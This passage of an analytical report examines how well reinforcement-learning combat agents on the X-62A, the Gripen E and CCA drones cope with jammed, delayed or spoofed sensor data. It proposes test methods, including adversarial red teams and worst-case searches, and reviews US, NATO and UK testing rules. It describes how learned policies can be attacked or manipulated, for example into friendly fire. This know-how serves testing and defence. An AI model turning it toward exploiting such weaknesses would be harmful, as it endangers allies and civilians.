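AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab has also tested its own agents aboard the Gripen E for about two years, on tasks that include assessing and denying an area and judging battle damage. According to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026), an agent has controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range.

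Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational use. He said the remaining obstacle was how quickly the Swedish air force and the defence procurement agency could absorb them, and estimated "months, or single digits of years". Saab's announcement gives no win rates and doesn't describe a test with missing or false data, so outsiders can't judge whether the agents are ready for a fight in which information is poor.

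Saab's new computing centre may help with training. AIN reports that it can simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time Saab's older computers needed for 1,200. This computing power weakens the case for giving an agent the full state to speed up its learning, although the agent still can't learn about a sensor fault that the simulator leaves out.

*FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two FQ-44A Fury drones flew together under Hivemind in Nevada on 26 October 2026. They are Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed ones. According to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026), this was the first time such drones had used Hivemind to fly in formation and carry out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

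Aircraft that coordinate also depend on messages from each other. If the two drones shared tracks over a working link, the flight showed that they could cooperate when both had much the same information. It would not necessarily reveal mistakes that can occur when one drone's data are newer than the other's. According to an automatically generated summary of Καραϊωσηφίδης's article, later tests are expected to cover limited communications and electronic warfare.

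The drones are moving quickly towards use. In *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had left Nevada for an exercise called Emerald Flag, where they will operate with crewed fighters in a larger scenario. The Air Force has already ordered both types into production and wants at least 500 such drones by 2032.

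### Which agents used reinforcement learning

Developers have confirmed that they trained some of these agents with reinforcement learning. Shield AI used it for its agents on the X-62A, and Helsing used it for Centaur. Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league where the best agents met increasingly capable opponents. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes training across ACE similarly, with agents rewarded for good decisions over billions of simulations.

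It is less certain which method Saab used for the agent that flew beyond visual range. AIN reports that Saab's training programme can produce reinforcement learning agents and hybrids that combine them with large language models. But Saab says its agents use "various AI techniques", so this one may have used something else, or several methods together.

Lockheed Martin doesn't name the training method for HAVE REMY or HAVE HEAT, and DARPA doesn't name it for VENOM. Billions of simulated missions suggest reinforcement learning, but engineers can also use simulations to tune or check hand-written rules. The training method is also uncertain for Hivemind on the BQM-177A and the FQ-44A. Shield AI combines several AI techniques and uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so the use of reinforcement learning on the X-62A doesn't show that these drones' tactics were learned the same way.

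### Flying skill and robustness

In the table, a dash means that the public accounts described here don't settle the point.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Source of data on the opponent | Information degraded on purpose | Figures released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Yes, for Shield AI's agents | Simulation | None reported | 12 flights |
| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Yes, for Shield AI's agents | The opponent itself | None reported | 21 flights up to or including the dogfights, and no takeovers by pilots |
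| Gripen E with Centaur, May and June 2025 | Yes | The Gripen's own sensors, on the third flight | Command-and-control data disabled | Three flights |
| BQM-177A, December 2025 | — | Simulation | None reported | Two drones against two simulated aircraft |
| X-62A, HAVE REMY, announced February 2026 | — | Probably simulation | None reported | More than 100 test points |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | — | Live infrared sensor | None reported | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
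| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | — | — | None reported | None |
| FQ-44A, October 2026 | — | — | — | Two drones in formation |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents, announced November 2026 | Possibly | — | None reported | About two years of trials |

There is fairly strong evidence that flying skill learned in simulators transfers to real aircraft. Agents from several developers have controlled at least three types of jet, and the X-62A's agents flew close to a crewed fighter without a safety pilot having to intervene. Differences from simulation appeared, but engineers could correct them between flights. A simulator with accurate flight dynamics is evidently good enough for training the flying part of the task.

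There is much less evidence of how well agents perform with real sensors. It comes from Centaur's third flight and HAVE HEAT, which both show that an agent can act on a real track of a real aircraft. Neither includes a comparison of performance with good and poor data, so they don't show how quickly performance falls as the track gets worse.

The table includes one test of deliberate information loss but gives no score for it. It includes no tests in which anyone fed an agent false data.

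A successful flight with good information doesn't show how a policy would perform with poor information. In the north-or-south problem, the defender trained with perfect information would score 1.0 in a field trial if an umpire told it where the attacker was. This matches its simulator score, so the sim-to-real gap would be zero, but its score would fall to 0.5 without the umpire's help. The X-62A's dogfights resembled the trial with the umpire because the opponent supplied its own position.

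Testing the agent with reliable data first was still sensible. A dogfight is dangerous even between human pilots, and unreliable data would have made it hard to tell whether an error came from the agent's flying or its sensing. Hefron told Defense News that the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing of AI agents in air combat. The flights met that goal and gave later programmes a proven way to add sensors one at a time.

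### What may be classified

Better evidence may exist but be classified. Hefron cited classification when he withheld the dogfight results, and the infrared data in HAVE HEAT were classified. Results with a jammed radar would be even more sensitive, because an enemy would learn from them which kinds of interference work. The lack of published tests with degraded data is therefore weak evidence that nobody has run them.

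Valpiani's remark about fog and friction is some evidence that classified tests had not settled how agents perform in those conditions. He was commandant of the Test Pilot School when it announced the dogfights and went on to manage AIR, so he probably knew much more than either programme had published, yet he still called the questions open in July 2026. However, he was also explaining why his programme was needed, and his remark was too general to rule out good results on particular faults.

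Commercial interests also affect what becomes public. Lockheed Martin, Saab, Helsing and Shield AI are selling their technology and gain little by publishing the conditions in which their agents fail. A claim of "robust sim-to-real transfer" should count for less than a number reported with its test conditions, especially when it isn't clear what the agent was robust to.

### Jamming and spoofing in the field

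Jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing are routine in the war in Ukraine, where each side tries to disrupt satellite navigation and the radio links to the other's drones. The war has therefore provided important experience with bad information, but mostly from systems that are not learned tactical policies.

Many small drones there have a human pilot who chooses the target and the approach. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Others use automatic guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target, and if the link fails, software keeps the target in the centre of the camera image and steers towards it. The software may use a neural network to recognise the target, but a person has already made the tactical decision. The drone's remaining task is similar to the one in Jamwal and Chebrolu's quadrotor tests.

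Success with such a drone shows that vehicle control and target tracking can continue after the radio link is lost. It doesn't show that a policy would choose a good target when its information is false, or withdraw and look again when it should. The result also suggests that tests of team policies should include long losses of communication, since a jammer can block a link for an entire attack.

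Fortune (2025) reports that Russian forces struck a hangar in Kyiv in April 2025, two weeks after 30 Shield AI employees had been doing research and development there. Engineers working in Ukraine can learn about wartime conditions first-hand, but their work there does not measure how well Hivemind copes with those conditions.

A test in Norway is more relevant. In 2025, Shield AI announced that Hivemind had flown an Airbus DT25 drone and tracked another aircraft "in permissive and degraded environments", according to Defense Daily. "Degraded" could refer to a jammed radio, lost satellite positioning or something else, and each would test a different part of the system. Without knowing the type and severity of the fault, we can't compare the result with the simulated experiments.

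L3Harris (2026) and Shield AI have also announced an autonomous electronic warfare flight. Electronic warfare includes detecting and jamming an enemy's signals as well as resisting interference, so the term alone does not show which of these the flight tested. An aircraft that jams enemy signals well could still follow a false track.

Recordings from jammed drones could improve the training of tactical policies. Designers could use them to measure how long real links stay down, how quickly false positions drift and which faults occur together. They could then simulate those patterns instead of the independent dropouts and evenly spread errors that many published experiments rely on.

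## How robustness to poor information can be tested

Recordings of real jamming would help testers simulate realistic faults. Testers would then need two measurements that are missing from the published flight results: how quickly a policy's performance falls as its information gets worse, and how much of that fall better training could prevent.

### One fault at a time

A fair test uses the same policy network, and the same tracking software to supply its observations, in every run. Testers first run the policy with clean data, then add delay, noise, missing data or deception, one fault at a time and at several levels of severity. They plot performance against the severity of each fault.

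Testers need to measure severity in physical units, such as metres of position error or seconds without a detection. Jamwal and Chebrolu set both noise and dropout to 0.2 in their quadrotor tests, but the noise was much harsher. Physical units also let testers mark on each plot how bad the fault gets on real equipment. The severity levels tested should be fairly close together, because performance can collapse between two of them, as Humanoid scores did between delays of 15 and 18 steps.

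The plot alone doesn't show whether a fall in performance was avoidable. To find out, testers can run two other controllers under the same fault: a policy trained with that fault, and a simple rule-based controller, such as pure pursuit, that receives the same data. All three should face the same starting positions and random errors, so that luck affects them equally. The win rates below are hypothetical.

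| Delay | Policy under test | Policy trained with delay | Rule-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 0.5 s | 84% | 84% | 69% |
| 1 s | 66% | 80% | 66% |
| 3 s | 30% | 62% | 55% |

At a delay of 3 seconds, the win rate of the policy under test has fallen by 60 percentage points. The policy trained with delay still wins 62%, so at least 32 of those points were lost because of how the policy under test was trained. The share may be larger, because a better training method might raise the win rate above 62%. At half a second, retraining would gain nothing. Beyond one second, the simple controller does better than the policy under test.

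This comparison depends on how well the retraining is done. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' Hopper tests, the smoothed policy scored nearly twice as much as the ordinary one under the strongest attack, but the policy that trained directly under attack did far worse than the ordinary one. Testing only the policy trained under attack would have suggested, wrongly, that the ordinary policy had nothing to gain from different training.

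Testers then combine the faults, because two faults that do little harm separately can do much more together. For example, an error in a target's measured velocity does not affect a position reading that is current, but it makes the agent's correction of a delayed reading less accurate.

### Relative reward

Relative reward, the reward under degraded information divided by the reward under clean information, is useful for comparing tasks with different scoring scales. But it can make weak policies look robust, as it did with the poorly trained StarCraft II agents that Dabholkar and colleagues tested. In Hopper, the policy trained under attack kept 24% of its clean reward under the strongest attack and the ordinary policy kept 23%. This makes them look about equally robust, although the ordinary policy scored 17 times as much. In Walker2d, the reward of the policy trained under attack fell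 from −11 to −12. Because both rewards were negative, its relative reward was about 1.1, which wrongly implies that the attack improved its performance.

The ratio also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. A policy that falls from 100 points to 60 has a relative reward of 0.6. If the designer adds a fixed bonus of 100 points to every engagement, the same policy falls from 200 to 160 and its relative reward becomes 0.8. Win rates avoid this problem because they have a natural zero, but a policy that rarely wins can still look robust. Testers should therefore publish both scores along with the ratio.

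### Wins, worst cases and safety violations

Even a win rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a policy wins 95% of engagements from nine starting positions and none from a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its win rate is still 85.5%. An enemy that discovers the weakness will try to start every engagement from the tenth position.

Testers should report the policy's performance in its worst condition separately, and they will often have to search for that condition. If a weakness appears in one engagement in 1,000, 299 random runs have only a 26% chance of including it. Training an adversary against the policy is a better way to find such weaknesses, and is how researchers found the ring attack on the Go program KataGo.

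Tests need to count safety violations separately from wins because a policy can commit them while winning. One policy might win 80% of engagements and withdraw from the rest, while another also wins 80% but sometimes fires on a friendly aircraft. An enemy might even prefer causing friendly fire to winning, and a test that counted only wins could miss an attack designed to provoke it. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon in June that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming allies or civilians, so that host countries would restrict American bases and overflights.

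A count of violations is also incomplete without the win rate, because a policy that avoids every fight will commit no violations but have no military use.

### How many runs are enough

If a policy fails in a share $p$ of engagements, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that $n$ successes leave open at 95% confidence:

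$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if no attempt failed in HAVE HEAT, its 27 intercepts would give a $p_{\max}$ of 10.5%, so the true failure rate could still be about one in ten. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one fails. To show that it is below 0.1%, which might be a more suitable standard for firing on friendly aircraft, they need 2,995 runs without a failure.

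These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Four delays, four noise levels, three dropout rates and three kinds of deception make $4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 144$ combinations. At 299 runs each, testing one controller takes 43,056 runs, and including the two comparison controllers triples that.

BVR Sim runs one-on-one combat at 104 times real speed on a desktop machine, so it could run 43,056 engagements of 16 minutes each in less than five days. At HAVE HEAT's rate of 27 intercepts in eight flights, the same number of intercepts would take nearly 12,800 flights. According to Search, flights in DARPA's ACE programme required months of planning by dozens of organisations and cost millions of dollars in flight time.

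A standard of no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails once in 1,000 engagements has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so on average it would miss the standard in about 37 of the 144 combinations. A policy that fails in exactly 1% of engagements would meet it in about seven combinations by luck. It would be better to run more trials, allow a few failures, and check whether they cluster around one fault.

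The calculation is also valid only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If every run has the same scripted opponent and starting position, 299 successes are weak evidence of how the policy would perform against any other opponent.

### Faults that nobody modelled

A simulator can test a policy only against the faults its developers included. If training and testing use the same fault model, a high score may mean only that the policy has learned that model. Swift's simulated tests used the same fault model as its training.

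Such a test can miss faults that were left out of training. The drone interceptor, for example, was trained with long gaps in detection but no false detections. Another 43,056 simulations with the same faults as in training would not have included the bird or other aircraft that it chased in flight.

More simulator runs can't reveal failures caused by faults that the simulator leaves out. If 5% of real engagements involve such a fault, and the policy fails in half of them, its real failure rate is at least 2.5%, even if the rate measured in the simulator is below 1%.

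A separate team could write the test faults and keep them from the designers. Testers could also leave one type of fault out of training and measure how the policy copes with it. The policy might do poorly, since Li, Mao and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of fault often did not carry over to another. This test would still be a better guide to how the policy handles surprises than a test on familiar faults.

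A fault model can also go out of date. As Search notes, sensors differ between aircraft models and even between versions of one model, and software or hardware changes can alter how a sensor performs. He calls rigid attempts to replicate detection performance exactly a "losing strategy" and built his own training environment, Tunnel, so that users could change its sensors quickly. In a week-long demonstration, he tried several observation designs, training methods and threats. Testers could likewise change the simulated sensors and repeat their tests after each sensor update.

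### Real equipment and human opponents

Recorded sensor data contain the sensor's actual noise, gaps and false detections, including ones that nobody thought to model. Testers can feed a recording to the tracking software, compare the tracks with the true positions, and check whether the policy's inputs stay within their training range. But a recording doesn't change with the policy's actions. If the policy turns left where the original pilot turned right, the radar would have pointed somewhere else, so the rest of the recording doesn't show what the radar would have detected. Recordings are therefore good for testing perception and single decisions but can't give a reliable win rate.

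Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real equipment, such as the flight computer or a radio, to a simulated world that responds to it. In ACE, these tests came between software-only simulation and live flight. They can reveal timing faults that software-only simulation leaves out, such as a slow computation or the running clock that disrupted an early version of the interceptor. But real equipment runs in real time, so 43,056 engagements of 16 minutes would take about 16 months on one test rig. Testers would have to pick the combinations that looked worst in the faster simulator.

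A live aircraft can also fight a simulated opponent, as the X-62A did in December 2022. Testers can then delay, distort or falsify the opponent's position before it reaches the agent. They could do the same in a dogfight where a real opponent transmits its own position. The safety pilot and any collision safeguards could keep the exact data while the agent received the degraded copy. This would add fairly little to the cost of a flight already planned. Testers could directly compare how the agent performs with good and poor information on a real aircraft, though only for faults they had chosen.

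Test flights are cheaper with small drones, but the results may not carry over to fighters. Search argues that conclusions drawn from drone simulations would probably not hold for high-performance aircraft, because drones differ from them in speed and manoeuvrability. The same objection seems to apply to tactics tested on real drones, but less so to tests of basic faults, such as a broken link or a detector that mistakes a bird for its target.

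Human red teams are the best available way to find weaknesses that the testers did not imagine. A red team tries to defeat the policy by any means an enemy could use, including jammers, decoys, feints and combinations that nobody planned for. It needs many attempts, and ideally access to the policy or a close copy, because an enemy may capture an aircraft or study its behaviour over many engagements. People and programs can also help each other find weaknesses. The Go expert who beat a KataGo program online had learned the method from a program trained to defeat KataGo.

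The red team's results don't show how often the policy would fail in ordinary use, because the team deliberately looks for the hardest cases. If the team beats the policy three times in ten, the policy may still do much better in typical engagements. If the team never wins, the policy may be robust, or the team may have had too little time.

### Official requirements in the United States

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. Its definition of failure includes failures caused by degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Weapons that use AI must also be resilient against spoofing and adversarial attacks.

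Another rule is that a weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that its operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Jamming may block that input, so testers would need to cut the link for a whole engagement and check that the weapon stops.

The requirements continue after the weapon is fielded. Changes to the system need further testing, and the responsible service has to watch for changes in the weapon's environment that call for more testing. If a fully autonomous weapon needed approval from senior officials, a modified version that faces substantially different enemy countermeasures needs their approval again.

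The directive sets no failure rate, confidence level or number of trials, so it doesn't specify whether 27 successes are enough or whether a programme needs 299 in each of 144 conditions. One senior official is responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. It also doesn't require testers to compare performance on clean data with performance on degraded data.

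The directive also requires tests to confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If those requirements assume working satellite navigation, a policy could meet them without ever being tested while satellite navigation is jammed. The rule about realistic countermeasures should prevent this, but officials have to decide which countermeasures count as realistic.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, and weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator need testing but not the senior review. An agent like Centaur, which signals to the pilot when to fire, might be one of these weapons, because the directive allows them to automate the timing of a shot. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

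### Changes ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and any version issued since may differ from the 2023 rules.

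The memorandum's definition of robustness is broader than the directive's test against design requirements. A robust system must maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That would cover jammed satellite navigation, even if the designers had assumed the signal would be available. But the definition doesn't specify the level of performance, and almost any system will fail if conditions are bad enough.

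The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These could settle questions such as sample size and fault severity. Officials can classify the methods, so outsiders may never learn them. A planned AI test range depends on funding.

In his letter, Gallego questioned whether a 90-day rewrite would allow enough analysis, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new directive compressed testing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in itself. This could help with poor information, because false tracks often arise in that software before reaching the aircraft or missile that acts on them.

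Liang's (2026) *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the existing review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The bill would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show testers the faults that their simulators leave out. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In autumn 2026, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

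### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing of safety, security and robustness within well-defined uses. The wording is close to that of the Pentagon's own AI principles. As with design requirements, a programme that defines its use narrowly enough can leave out the conditions in which its tactical policy would fail. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, governs how programmes put that policy into practice. Neither the NATO principles nor the 2022 policy sets a failure rate or lists the information faults that a test must include.
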